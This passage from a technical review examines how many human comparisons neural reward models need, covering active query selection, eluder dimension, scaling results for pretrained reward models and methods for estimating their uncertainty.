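Verma and colleagues use these gradients in Neural-ADB, an algorithm that chooses comparisons for a neural reward model. In each round, the algorithm picks the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses. A pair is more uncertain the less earlier comparisons have covered its z. For that prompt, the algorithm selects the response with the highest estimated reward and a second response that combines a high estimate and high uncertainty. After a person compares the two, the algorithm retrains the network on all the comparisons so far. At the end, it returns the response with the highest estimated reward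 for each prompt.

Their theorem limits how far the chosen response can fall short of the best one on the worst prompt, where the shortfall is largest. After T comparisons, the shortfall is at most about √(d̃/T), ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing it to 0.1 would take on the order of 7,000 comparisons if d̃ stayed at 70, and 3.7 million if d̃ were 37,000.

The theorem does not apply to networks of ordinary size. Its linear approximation adds an error proportional to T^(4/3)/w^(1/6), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of comparisons and w is the network's width. With 60 comparisons, this ratio falls to 1 only when the width reaches 60^8, or about 170 trillion units. The networks in the experiments had 50 units per layer.

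The proof also has a gap. At one step it bounds the uncertainty about every pair by the uncertainty in the direction that the comparisons have covered least. If a network has more weights than there are comparisons, some directions remain uncovered, and this bound does not shrink as T grows. The theorem requires networks so wide that they all have more weights than comparisons. The rate may still be correct, but this proof does not establish it.

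For very wide networks, a standard argument gives a weaker rate of about d̃/√T if the learner always asks the question it is most uncertain about. Its uncertainty about the last question then can't exceed its average uncertainty over all the questions, which d̃ limits. With d̃ at 70, reaching a shortfall of 0.1 would take on the order of 490,000 comparisons. That is far more than 7,000, but the number still depends on d̃ rather than on the number of weights.

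Verma and colleagues tested Neural-ADB with simulated answers and ten options per round on three invented reward functions, each a square, sine or cosine of a single weighted sum of 20 inputs. The version described above had the smallest worst-case shortfall for two of the functions and the smallest average shortfall for all three. These functions are favourable cases because the learner has to find only one set of weights and how the reward varies with the weighted sum.

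A network that starts from random weights does not need more labels just because it has more weights. Whether it can easily learn the reward from its raw inputs matters much more. A reward based on a robot's speed and joint angles may well be easy to learn, in which case a few dozen comparisons can give useful predictions. An untrained network that scores text would also have to learn what the words mean from the comparisons, so it would need far more labels whatever its size.

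### Pretraining and intrinsic dimension

Engineers avoid this problem by pretraining the network on other data, usually to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Training on the comparisons then only has to adjust a network that can already distinguish, for example, a polite answer from a rude one.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed a way to measure how much adjustment a task takes. They keep the starting weights θ₀ fixed, draw a random matrix A with k columns, and train only the k numbers in the list u:

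θ = θ₀ + Au.

They then repeat the training with larger and larger k until the network reaches about 90% of its usual performance. That value of k is the intrinsic dimension, and in their experiments it was often far smaller than the number of weights. Zhou and Biyik found something similar for a reward model of a simulated walking robot. With enough dimensions, a random subspace worked at least as well as one they had derived from the course of training.

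Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured intrinsic dimension in pretrained language models. It fell as pretraining went on, and it tended to be lower in larger models, even though they have more weights. A likely reason is that a larger model has already learned more of the distinctions that a new task requires, so fewer directions need adjusting.

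Intrinsic dimension counts the numbers that training has to adjust. The number of labels needed also depends on how precisely each of those numbers must be set, and each noisy answer carries little information. If training only has to adjust a few hundred numbers, a reward model could plausibly need about as many labels as a linear reward with a few hundred features. Aghajanyan and colleagues studied language tasks such as recognising paraphrases, so their results support this only indirectly for reward models.

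Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that pretrained networks apply what they learn from some comparisons to very different ones. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 800,000 pairs of answers from the mathematics board of the forum StackExchange. It predicted people's choices between chatbot responses with 62.9% accuracy. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from all of StackExchange reached 62.8%.

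### Reward models of different sizes

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found that the accuracy of reward models for summaries rose with the number of comparisons and the size of the model. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy more than doubling the number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its labels. Models of every size did little better than chance until they had enough comparisons, after which larger models generally improved faster as the data grew.

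The Skywork-Reward-V2 models of Liu and colleagues show a similar balance between size and data. All of them trained on the same 26 million pairs, and their average scores on seven benchmarks rose with size:

| Weights (Qwen3 models) | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| 4 billion | 77.8 |
| 8 billion | 79.3 |

This is about 2.2 points per doubling of size. An earlier model from the same series, with 8 billion weights and about 80,000 training pairs, scored 69.1. The new model of the same size scored higher, by roughly 1.2 points per doubling of the data. The figure for data is rough because the two models started from different language models and the larger data set was filtered more carefully.

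Wang and colleagues provide a closer comparison between sizes. They trained models with 7 and 72 billion weights on three sets of preferences, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly on five of their tests, after a correction for length and formatting:

| Test | 7 billion: 7,000 / 100,000 / 800,000 pairs | 72 billion: 7,000 / 100,000 / 800,000 pairs |
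|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbots | 63.3 / 63.2 / 66.2 | 64.8 / 65.1 / 68.1 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 63.6 / 65.6 / 68.0 | 70.2 / 72.4 / 79.0 |
| Correct mathematics | 70.7 / 72.1 / 76.6 | 72.8 / 73.7 / 87.8 |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 78.9 / 81.7 / 83.4 | 83.1 / 87.3 / 87.9 |
| Harmlessness | 72.7 / 69.7 / 62.9 | 69.4 / 69.6 / 60.5 |

With 7,000 pairs, the larger model, which had ten times as many weights, did better than the smaller one on 14 of Wang and colleagues' 18 reward model tests, tied on one and did worse on three. This is evidence against the number of labels having to grow as fast as the number of weights, because the larger model would then have been at its greatest disadvantage with so few pairs. The larger model trained on 7,000 pairs also roughly matched the smaller model trained on 800,000, doing better on eight tests, tying on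 one and doing worse on nine.

The three sets differ in more than size, which is why harmlessness could get worse with more data. Comparing the two models on the same set is therefore more reliable than comparing results between sets. Predictions of people's choices also improved little, with about a hundred times as many pairs raising the smaller model's accuracy by less than three percentage points.

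Training on forum votes first can replace some of the later comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained models on 15 million pairs of forum answers that already had votes, then on the three preference sets. With forum training and 7,000 preference pairs, the smaller model judged 86.6% of the well-written but wrong answers correctly, compared with 83.4% after training on 800,000 preference pairs alone. For people's choices between chatbots, forum training raised its accuracy with 7,000 pairs only from 63.3% to 64.9%, still below the 66.2% with 800,000 pairs.

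The forum training also helped larger models more. On six tests with objectively correct answers, the model with 1.5 billion weights did not improve with more forum pairs, the one with 7 billion improved on some tests but got worse on others, and only the one with 72 billion improved on all six. On tests of subjective preference, more pairs did not steadily improve any of the models. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the people or programs that labelled the tests value different things, such as brevity or detail, in which case more forum pairs would not fix the mismatch.

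*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) follows the set-up of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion weights supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights learned from them. A curve based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the results well at all three sizes. Each prompt came with 300 pairs of responses, so the 600 comparisons cover only two prompts and the 300,000 cover 1,000.

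Larger reward models can also be better for training other models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, which write out their judgements, to train a language model with 4 billion weights. When the reward models answered without reasoning first, each doubling of their size added about 136 Elo points to the trained model's rating, a gap that corresponds to winning about 69% of direct comparisons. The advantage of size was less regular among reward models that reasoned first, where the one with 8 billion weights did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

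Pretrained reward models with more weights usually make better predictions from the same number of comparisons. Even the largest models keep improving with hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Most of these comparisons come from many different people or from other models, so the results don't show how many comparisons a large pretrained model would need from one person to learn how that person's preferences differ from other people's.

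## What choosing the questions can save

The more one answer reveals about all the others, the more comparisons a program can save by choosing its questions. If a reward depends on a single number, ten chosen comparisons can determine it as precisely as 2,000 random ones. For very flexible reward functions, choosing the questions may save few comparisons or none.

### Halving the possibilities

Suppose a passenger has an ideal driving speed somewhere between 0 and 100 km/h and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. If she prefers 60 to 40, her ideal is above their midpoint, 50. The program can then ask about 70 and 80, whose midpoint is 75, and keep halving the range. Ten answers narrow it to about 0.1 km/h. If the program picks the midpoints at random, n answers leave a range of 200/(n + 2) km/h on average, so the same precision takes about 2,000 answers.

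A linear reward with d weights works similarly. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and the program looks for a pair whose plane cuts the remaining region roughly in half. Finding the direction of the weight vector to within ε can then take on the order of d log₂(1/ε) answers, compared with d/ε for random questions. For ten weights, ignoring constant factors, this is 43 answers instead of 200 at ε = 0.05, and 100 instead of 10,000 at ε = 0.001. The difference grows with precision because a random plane is less likely to cross the remaining region as it shrinks.

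These numbers assume that people always answer correctly. If every answer were right 84% of the time, however close the options, the program could repeat each question and take the majority answer, which would multiply the total number of questions by a moderate factor. Errors are a bigger problem under the Bradley–Terry model, where answers are nearly random when two options have almost equal rewards. The most useful questions are those where the program can't tell which option is better, and as its estimate improves, these are increasingly pairs with almost equal rewards.

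Suppose only one weight is unknown and the options differ by at most 1 in the feature it multiplies. After n answers, the standard error of the estimate is at least about 2/√n, no matter which questions the program asks. Reducing the error to 0.05 therefore takes at least about 1,600 answers, and reducing it to 0.025 takes four times as many. Each answer can halve the range of possible weights only while the undecided pairs differ enough for people to answer reliably.

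### Ranking 1,000 items

There are 1,000! possible orders of 1,000 unrelated items. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 8,530, so sorting the items takes at least that many comparisons in the worst case. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, showed how much the number of comparisons falls if the items have known positions in a space with d dimensions, as songs might if placed by tempo and loudness. They assume that each person has an ideal point in this space and ranks the items by their distance from it. A linear reward is a special case, with the ideal point extremely far away.

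The number of possible rankings of n items in d dimensions grows only as n^(2d). For 1,000 items in two dimensions, there are about 125 billion possible rankings, so identifying one takes at least about 37 bits. In ten dimensions, it takes at least about 167 bits.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to this minimum. Every pair of items has a boundary halfway between them, and the person's answer shows which side the ideal point is on. The answers so far confine the ideal point to a small region. The algorithm takes the items in random order and considers comparing each new item with every earlier one, but it asks the person only if their boundary crosses that region. Otherwise it infers the answer from previous answers.

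After k items have been ranked, the chance that a new boundary crosses the region is on the order of d/k². The next item has k possible comparisons, so only about d/k of them need an answer. The total over all n items is on the order of d log n questions. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum. But the d log n result is an average over the possible rankings, and in two or more dimensions some arrangements take at least n − 1 questions.

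Finding the exact ranking takes far more questions if they are chosen at random. According to Jamieson and Nowak's bound, a program would need to ask about at least 353,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs to have an even chance of determining the order of 1,000 items in two dimensions. The practical difference is smaller, because an exact ranking depends on a few pairs that are almost tied. With reliable answers, a few hundred random comparisons would probably put 99% of the pairs in the right order.

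The advantage also shrinks when people supply the answers. Jamieson and Nowak tested a more robust version of the algorithm on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were to one another. In two dimensions, it used 14.5% of the comparisons, or about 700. With perfect answers, it could have needed as few as 24. It still got 31% of all the comparisons wrong. The two-dimensional map, which they had fitted to all the judgements, got 23% wrong. Adding a third dimension reduced this only to 21%, so most of the map's errors must have another cause, possibly inconsistent judgements.

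### Information gain

When answers are unreliable, a single answer rarely rules out a reward model completely. The program can then score each question by its information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward model:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Each reward model predicts the probability that the person will prefer A, and the averages weight the models by how likely they are.

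Suppose two models are equally likely to be right, and one predicts a 90% chance that the person will choose A, while the other predicts 10%. The average prediction is 50%, so the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Knowing which model is right would reduce this to H(0.9), or about 0.47 bits. The information gain is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If the person chooses A, the probability that the first model is right rises from 50% to 90%.

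If both models predict 50%, the answer is just as uncertain, but knowing the right model wouldn't make it any easier to predict. The information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The table gives more cases with two equally likely models:

| One model predicts | The other predicts | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 50% | 0.15 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
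| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

At 0.53 bits per answer, getting the 37 bits needed to rank 1,000 items in two dimensions would therefore take at least 70 answers. But a program that chooses questions by information gain may ask many questions about parts of the reward function that will never affect what a robot does, because information gain counts all bits equally.

### Why flexible functions leave less to save

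Halving works because one answer about a linear reward rules out weights that would have affected every other comparison. In the cube full of bumps, an answer about one cell reveals nothing about the others, so asking about every cell once in random order works as well as any chosen order. If the random questions can repeat, covering 90% of the cells takes about 2.6 times as many questions as choosing them to avoid repeats. That factor is the same for two inputs as for ten.

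This is still true when measurements are equally noisy everywhere. The program still has to determine the sign of every bump, and random sampling already achieves the best possible rate of (1/ε)^(2+d/β) for a function with β derivatives. So choosing where to measure can't improve the worst-case rate for functions that may be equally rough everywhere, as long as the error is averaged over the whole cube.

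Choosing the questions helps more when the difficult part of the function is in one place. In *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* (2005), Castro, Willett and Nowak compared the limits of active and random sampling for two classes of functions and found that active sampling is significantly faster in some regimes. This can happen when a reward has a sharp boundary. Suppose a passenger cares only whether a drive is safe. Once the program has roughly located the boundary between safe and unsafe drives, it can ask only about drives near it.

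If each of the d input axes is divided into ten parts, a smooth boundary passes through roughly 10^(d−1) of the 10^d cells. With three inputs, the program can limit its questions to about 100 of the 1,000 cells. With ten inputs, a similar tenfold reduction still leaves about a billion cells, far too many to ask people about.

### A single neuron can be hard to learn

The eluder dimension of a class of functions measures how many times in a row a learner can meet an input whose value the earlier answers leave open. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it, in essence, as the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, … with the following property. For every xᵢ, some function in the class has squared differences from the true function that add up to at most ε² over all the earlier inputs, but differs from the true function by more than ε at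 xᵢ.

For linear functions with d weights, the eluder dimension is on the order of d log(R/ε), where R is the maximum length of the weight vector. Answers in d different directions nearly determine the rest, so few later answers differ much from what the learner predicts. For a single ReLU neuron, which returns max(0, θ · x + b), the eluder dimension can be exponential in d.

To see why, suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, θ is a vector u of length 1, and b is −0.95. The neuron's output is then zero except within about 18 degrees of u, and it rises to 0.05 at u. In ten dimensions, this region covers about 1/260,000 of the ball's surface. Multiplying θ and b by 20 raises the peak to 1 without enlarging the region.

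If a person's reward has this form and the program doesn't know u, nearly every question compares two outcomes from the flat part. The answer to such a question is random and shows only that the peak is somewhere else. A comparison can locate the peak only if at least one of its two outcomes lies within 18 degrees of it. Checking all the directions therefore takes at least 130,000 comparisons, however the program chooses them.

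Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a ReLU neuron with d inputs is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). In their proof, they find this many points on the sphere that are far enough apart for a neuron to peak at any one of them and be zero at all the others. With R = 2 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 100,000 for ten inputs and ten billion for twenty.

Nonlinear functions don't always cause this difficulty. A parity function of 20 yes/no inputs depends only on whether the number of "yes" inputs in a particular subset is odd or even. Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension of these functions is at most 20. Writing them all as weighted sums passed through an increasing function would take at least 1,023 features.

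### When eluder dimension is too pessimistic

Eluder dimension describes the worst possible order of questions, and a well-designed program would choose a better one. Suppose a list has 1,000 speeds, and a passenger accepts every speed below some unknown limit. A program that asks about them one by one, starting with the slowest, might need all 1,000 questions because the earlier answers never settle the next one, so the eluder dimension is 1,000. A program that asks about the middle speed each time, and so rules out half the remaining list, finds the limit in ten questions.

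Li and colleagues therefore also consider the star number, which requires each function to agree with the true one on all the other inputs, including the later ones. It is 2 in the speed example. For yes/no functions, earlier researchers had found that the star number closely describes how many labels active learning needs in the worst case. For the ReLU neuron, however, the star number is also exponential, and asking the questions in a better order doesn't help to find a narrow peak.

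Another reply is that useful networks may not contain such peaks. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studies a program that repeatedly picks an option, receives a noisy reward and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The true reward is the sum of k ReLU neurons with b = 0 and weight vectors of length 1. Each neuron is then flat on only half of the sphere, so even randomly chosen options reveal something about it.

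The algorithm first picks options at random until it has estimated each neuron's direction fairly accurately, up to its sign. These estimates locate the boundary where each neuron switches on. Away from these boundaries, the reward is linear in 2kd features, so the algorithm can switch to a standard method for linear rewards. After the random phase, the total reward it loses over T rounds, compared with always picking the best option, grows as kd√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

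The number of picks required in the random phase is polynomial in k and d, but enormous. With two neurons and ten inputs, the formula gives at least 80 billion, before constants and logarithms. In simulations, Xu and colleagues used only 20 random picks, and their algorithm still did much better over 1,000 rounds than several alternatives, including ones that trained neural networks. These results suggest that eluder dimension is a poor guide to ordinary ReLU rewards. They don't contradict the exponential bound, because the narrow peaks need a negative b. The algorithm also received numerical rewards, which are more informative than comparisons.

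Xu and colleagues also criticise guarantees based on effective dimension (d̃), such as those Verma and colleagues give for comparisons. Even for ReLU networks with one layer, the best known upper bound on d̃ grows as T^((d−1)/d), where T is the number of questions and d the number of inputs. With ten inputs this is T^0.9, so a shortfall limit of d̃/√T would grow as T^0.4 and guarantee nothing, unless the data happened to involve only a few directions.

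### From classification to pairs

Most guarantees for active learning concern classification, where a learner sorts single items into two classes. They carry over to comparisons if we treat a pair of outcomes, A and B, as one item and label it by whether A is better. The reward model classifies the pair correctly if it gives the better outcome the higher estimated reward.

A classification guarantee doesn't cover the size of the difference in reward between two outcomes. It may also require more labels than necessary, because a general classifier doesn't use the fact that both outcomes get their rewards from the same function. If each outcome has five inputs, the classifier has to learn a function of ten inputs, while the reward function has only five. Lower bounds for classification may not apply to learning rewards, since the hardest classification problem might not correspond to any reward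 function.

Zhu and Nowak's guarantees depend on how many items are close calls. Zhu and Nowak assume that the share of items for which the probability of a "yes" is within τ of 50% is at most a constant times τ^q. If q = 0, this is no restriction, and choosing the questions doesn't improve the rate. For comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, q = 1 is a natural assumption, which holds if the reward differences within pairs aren't concentrated around zero.

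For items with D inputs and a probability function with β derivatives, the numbers of labels grow as follows:

- random questions: (1/ε)^((2 + q + D/β)/(1 + q))
- chosen questions, at best: (1/ε)^((2 + D/β)/(1 + q))

Here ε is how much more often the network is wrong than the best possible classifier. With D = 10, β = 1 and q = 1, the exponents of 1/ε are 6.5 for random labels and 6 for chosen ones. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, this gives about 290 million random labels or 64 million chosen ones. The ratio between the two formulas is (1/ε)^(q/(1+q)), which doesn't depend on the number of inputs, D. The ratio is 4.5 in this example, and it is always less than 1/ε, which is 20 here. Choosing the questions can reduce the number of labels by a useful factor, but the number still grows exponentially with D.

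Even this saving isn't certain, because Zhu and Nowak prove it in full only under additional conditions on the data. Their algorithm asks about an item only if two networks compatible with the earlier answers disagree about it. If the set of disputed items shrinks slowly, the algorithm may do no better than one that asks random questions.

### Permission to abstain

Comparisons on which people are almost evenly split take up a large share of the labels. If people prefer A to B 51% of the time, it takes almost 7,000 answers to establish with 95% confidence that they prefer A more often than B. Zhu and Nowak therefore also consider a classifier that may abstain. Each abstention counts as slightly fewer errors than a random guess would make on average, for example 0.49 instead of 0.5.

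With this option, the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), even if q is 0. The rule seems reasonable for reward models. A 51% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.04, so treating such a pair as a tie would do little harm.

The number of inputs still matters. Let γ be the difference between 0.5 and the cost of abstaining, which is 0.01 in the example. The number of labels can grow as 1/γ to a power that increases with the number of inputs. Zhu and Nowak prove that no active learner can avoid this in general, even if the probability function is a single ReLU neuron. If the exponent were equal to the number of inputs, ten inputs and γ = 0.1 would require ten billion labels.

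Zhu and Nowak find a much lower total for functions that networks with one hidden layer can represent with limited weights. When q = 0, the exponent of 1/ε is (4D + 6)/(D + 3), which is below 4 for any number of inputs. This improvement comes from the type of function, since choosing questions doesn't improve the rate at q = 0. The lower total is compatible with the difficulty of finding a narrow peak because ε is an average over all items. A peak that covers one 260,000th of the outcomes hardly affects the average, but it would matter to an agent looking for the highest reward.

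### Choosing near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply the classification view to linear rewards with known features. They aim to order every pair in a fixed pool correctly with as few answers as possible. Many earlier methods are designed to reduce uncertainty about all the weights or all the pairs, but Zhao and Jun argue that the choice of question should also depend on how close each pair is to a tie.

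Suppose the program estimates one reward difference as 2, give or take 1, and another as 0.1, give or take 0.3. The first estimate is less precise, but it already shows which option is better. The second difference could be positive or negative, so the program should request a comparison of that pair.

To turn this into an objective, let z be the difference between the features of the two options, so that their reward difference is z · θ. If the program devotes a share λ_z of its questions to each pair z, its information about the weights is proportional to

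H = Σ λ_z σ′(z · θ) zzᵀ,

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Its uncertainty about a pair is then proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Zhao and Jun choose the shares that minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |z · θ|.

The denominator is small for near-ties, so these pairs require the most precise estimates. Asking about another pair can also help if that pair involves the same weights.

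Because θ is unknown, the program works in rounds. It estimates θ from an initial set of answers, calculates the shares, asks the questions, and removes the pairs whose order it can now determine with confidence. At the end it asks the whole list of questions again and fits the final model to the new answers, because the confidence formula isn't valid for questions chosen using earlier answers.

The main term in the guarantee, which Zhao and Jun call ρ*, is the square of the smallest achievable ratio. They prove a lower bound for any method that works on all problems of this kind. Apart from logarithms, ρ* exceeds this lower bound by at most a constant factor, which is about 19 if reward differences can be as large as 5.

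The other terms can be much larger in practice. The formula for the initial set alone gives about three million questions for 100 pairs with ten features, reward differences of up to 1 and a 5% chance of failure. In their experiments, Zhao and Jun used five questions per feature instead of the formula.

They also propose a simpler greedy rule, which always asks about the pair with the largest value of

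uncertainty − |estimated reward difference|.

In the example above, the values are 1 − 2 = −1 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rule picks the second pair. Suppose ten pairs each depend on a different weight. Nine have a reward difference of 1, and the tenth has a difference of 0.1. A method that reduces all the uncertainties evenly needs on the order of 10/0.1² = 1,000 answers. The greedy rule needs 10 + 1/0.1² = 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

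This saving matters only if near-ties need to be ranked correctly. Ranking a pair with a reward difference of 0.01 could take on the order of 10,000 answers, but choosing the worse option would lose only 0.01 of reward. The greedy rule also gives low scores to pairs whose order is clear but whose reward difference isn't. If two equally likely models put a difference at 1 and 5, they predict that the better option will be chosen 73% and 99% of the time, and the information gain from asking is about 0.13 bits. The greedy rule gives this question a negative score, even though the answer would help a program that needs to know how much better one outcome is.

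Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless chatbot responses. They used a fixed language model with 2 billion parameters to convert the texts into numerical features, and trained only a linear reward on top. They retrieved recorded human answers in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward predicted new preferences more accurately when the greedy rule chose the questions than when they were chosen at random or by four other active methods.

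They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. On average, the greedy rule did better than every alternative, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The test of the method with rounds used 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. Forty were near-ties that all depended on the same direction in addition to the true weight vector. After both 10,048 and 20,000 answers, the method had settled the order of more pairs than any alternative. The worst alternative was to ask only about the pairs with the smallest estimated difference. It used most of its questions on the 40 near-ties, so the answers gave too little information about the other directions to settle many of the easy pairs.

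## Estimating what a neural reward model does not know

Information gain and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule both require an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. A computer can calculate this directly for a linear reward with 15 features, but has to approximate it for a neural network. Some of the most popular approximations have worked badly for reward models.

To calculate information gain, a program has to draw plausible reward models from the posterior. Even for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) posterior, the number of entries in the covariance matrix is the square of the number of weights. For the network with 5,377 weights, the matrix has 28.9 million entries and takes up about 116 megabytes. Zhou and Biyik tested computing time on networks with up to about two million weights. A matrix for two million weights would have four trillion entries and take up 16 terabytes.

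With few labels, a program could avoid most of this storage. In a Gaussian approximation, each answer reduces the uncertainty in only one direction, which depends on the difference between the gradients of the two outcomes. If all the weights start out equally uncertain, then after 68 answers the program needs to store only 68 lists of 5,377 numbers, or about 366,000 numbers. For a reward model with 6 billion weights, 68 answers would still require more than 400 billion numbers.

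A Gaussian also has only one peak, while the posterior over a neural network's weights can have many. Some peaks are harmless copies, since swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the rewards. Other peaks fit the answers collected so far equally well but predict different answers to new questions, and a Gaussian around one peak leaves them out.

### Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximation

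An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, such as the three that Christiano and colleagues used. The networks usually differ in their starting weights and in the order of the data, and the program treats them as samples from the posterior. They can end up at different peaks of the posterior, which is an advantage over a Gaussian. However, researchers usually keep ensembles small because the computer has to train every network, and retrain them all when new answers arrive. Zhou and Biyik followed common practice and used five. If a tenth of the plausible reward models predict a different answer from the rest, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance of containing none of that tenth. With 100 samples, the chance is below 0.01%.

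Dropout needs only one network. During training, the program repeatedly sets a random selection of weights to zero, with a probability of 30% per weight in Zhou and Biyik's version. It keeps doing this after training, and each selection gives a slightly different network. Sampling networks this way takes little computation, but the samples may not represent the posterior well. Engineers fix the percentage in advance, so the samples won't necessarily agree more as answers accumulate. Zhou and Biyik cite earlier work that found dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

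The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It places a Gaussian around the trained weights, which is narrow in directions where a small change would make the fit much worse. A common version has the covariance matrix

(αI + Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ)⁻¹.

The sum runs over the answered comparisons, z is the difference between the two gradients, and p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first option. A higher α means less uncertainty before the first answer. If the model has a single weight and α = z = 1, each answer about a near-tie adds 0.25 to the sum. Sixty such answers reduce the variance from 1 to 1/16, and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25.

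This Gaussian covers only one peak, and because its shape is based on the region near the trained weights, it may be inaccurate further away. The matrix is also as large as before unless engineers simplify it or include only some of the weights. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the computer had to retrain the network and recalculate the approximation after every answer.

### Language model ensembles in 2022

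Christiano and colleagues trained their ensembles from scratch. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether ensembles also work when every member starts from the same pretrained language model. They wanted to need fewer labels because, by their estimate, comparing two summaries takes about five minutes, so 100,000 comparisons take four years of full-time work.

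Their main model had 417 million weights. For each member of the ensemble, they copied it, replaced the last layer with random weights, and trained the whole copy on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. To make the members differ more, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, separately for each member, so each member learned from about half of the data.

The program had a pool of 92,858 comparisons that people had already answered. It repeatedly drew 16 of them at random, chose one and looked up the answer, until it had 4,096 answers. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing:

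- the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%
- the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly picked member

Over five runs, none of them was significantly more accurate than random choice.

A model may predict a probability close to 50% because it has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because people are split (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving's predicted probabilities were quite accurate overall, but the share of people who preferred one summary varied a lot from pair to pair. A program that selects pairs with predictions near 50% will therefore choose many on which people disagree.

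Disagreement between the members should avoid this problem, so Gleave and Irving tested whether it indicated where the ensemble was wrong. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and let it answer in place of people, so they knew the exact probability of each answer. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and compared the members' disagreement about each pair with the actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Giving each member different data made no significant difference.

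Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed as long as the weights stay close to their starting values, but then the members also stay close to each other and make the same mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by pretraining several models separately. They suggested doing so, or using thousands of members. Irving later worked on epistemic neural networks, which estimate uncertainty without a full ensemble.

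The experiment also limited how much active learning could help. Even when trained on all the comparisons, the 417-million-weight model agreed with people only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program chose from only 16 candidates at a time, all from an existing collection that may not have contained any especially informative pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence about today's much larger and more accurate reward models, but it shows that networks can disagree for reasons that have little to do with their errors.

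### Uncertainty in the last layer

A program can also limit the calculation to the last layer of a single network. The reward is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs, so if the earlier layers stay fixed, the reward is a linear function of known features. For a last layer with 64 inputs, the covariance matrix of the weights has 4,096 entries.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply methods from the statistics of experimental design to this layer. They published the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Active Reward Modeling*. Their criterion uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely a set of comparisons determines the weights:

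F = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

Here z is the difference between the two responses' last-layer features. The sum is the same as in the Laplace approximation, but with only the last layer's weights. Because p depends on the true reward, the program replaces p with the current model's prediction.

A comparison contributes a lot if the responses have very different features (a large z) and the answer is hard to predict (p near 0.5). These two aims often conflict, because responses with very different features tend to have very different rewards. The table shows the information from one comparison when the reward depends on a single feature with a weight of 1:

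| Difference in the feature | Chance of picking the better response | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 |

The information is highest at a difference of about 2.4. When the difference is smaller, the answer is too random to reveal much about the weight, and when it is larger, almost any plausible weight predicts the same answer. Shen and colleagues compare a question with a large difference to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner.

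With several features, the program's comparisons also have to cover different directions. Shen and colleagues therefore choose the comparisons that maximize the determinant of F, a rule statisticians call D-optimality. Suppose there are two features and the program can ask about two near-ties, each with a z of length 1. The determinant is zero if both near-ties differ only in the first feature, because the answers give no information about the second weight. It rises to 1/16 if one differs only in the first feature and the other only in the second.

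A second version of the rule adds the information from earlier answers to F. One more comparison then raises the logarithm of the determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀF⁻¹z).

Half of this amount is the expected reduction in the uncertainty of a Gaussian posterior, so the rule approximates information gain, restricted to the last layer. It needs no samples, and Shen and colleagues note that it is fast enough to pick questions while someone is using a program.

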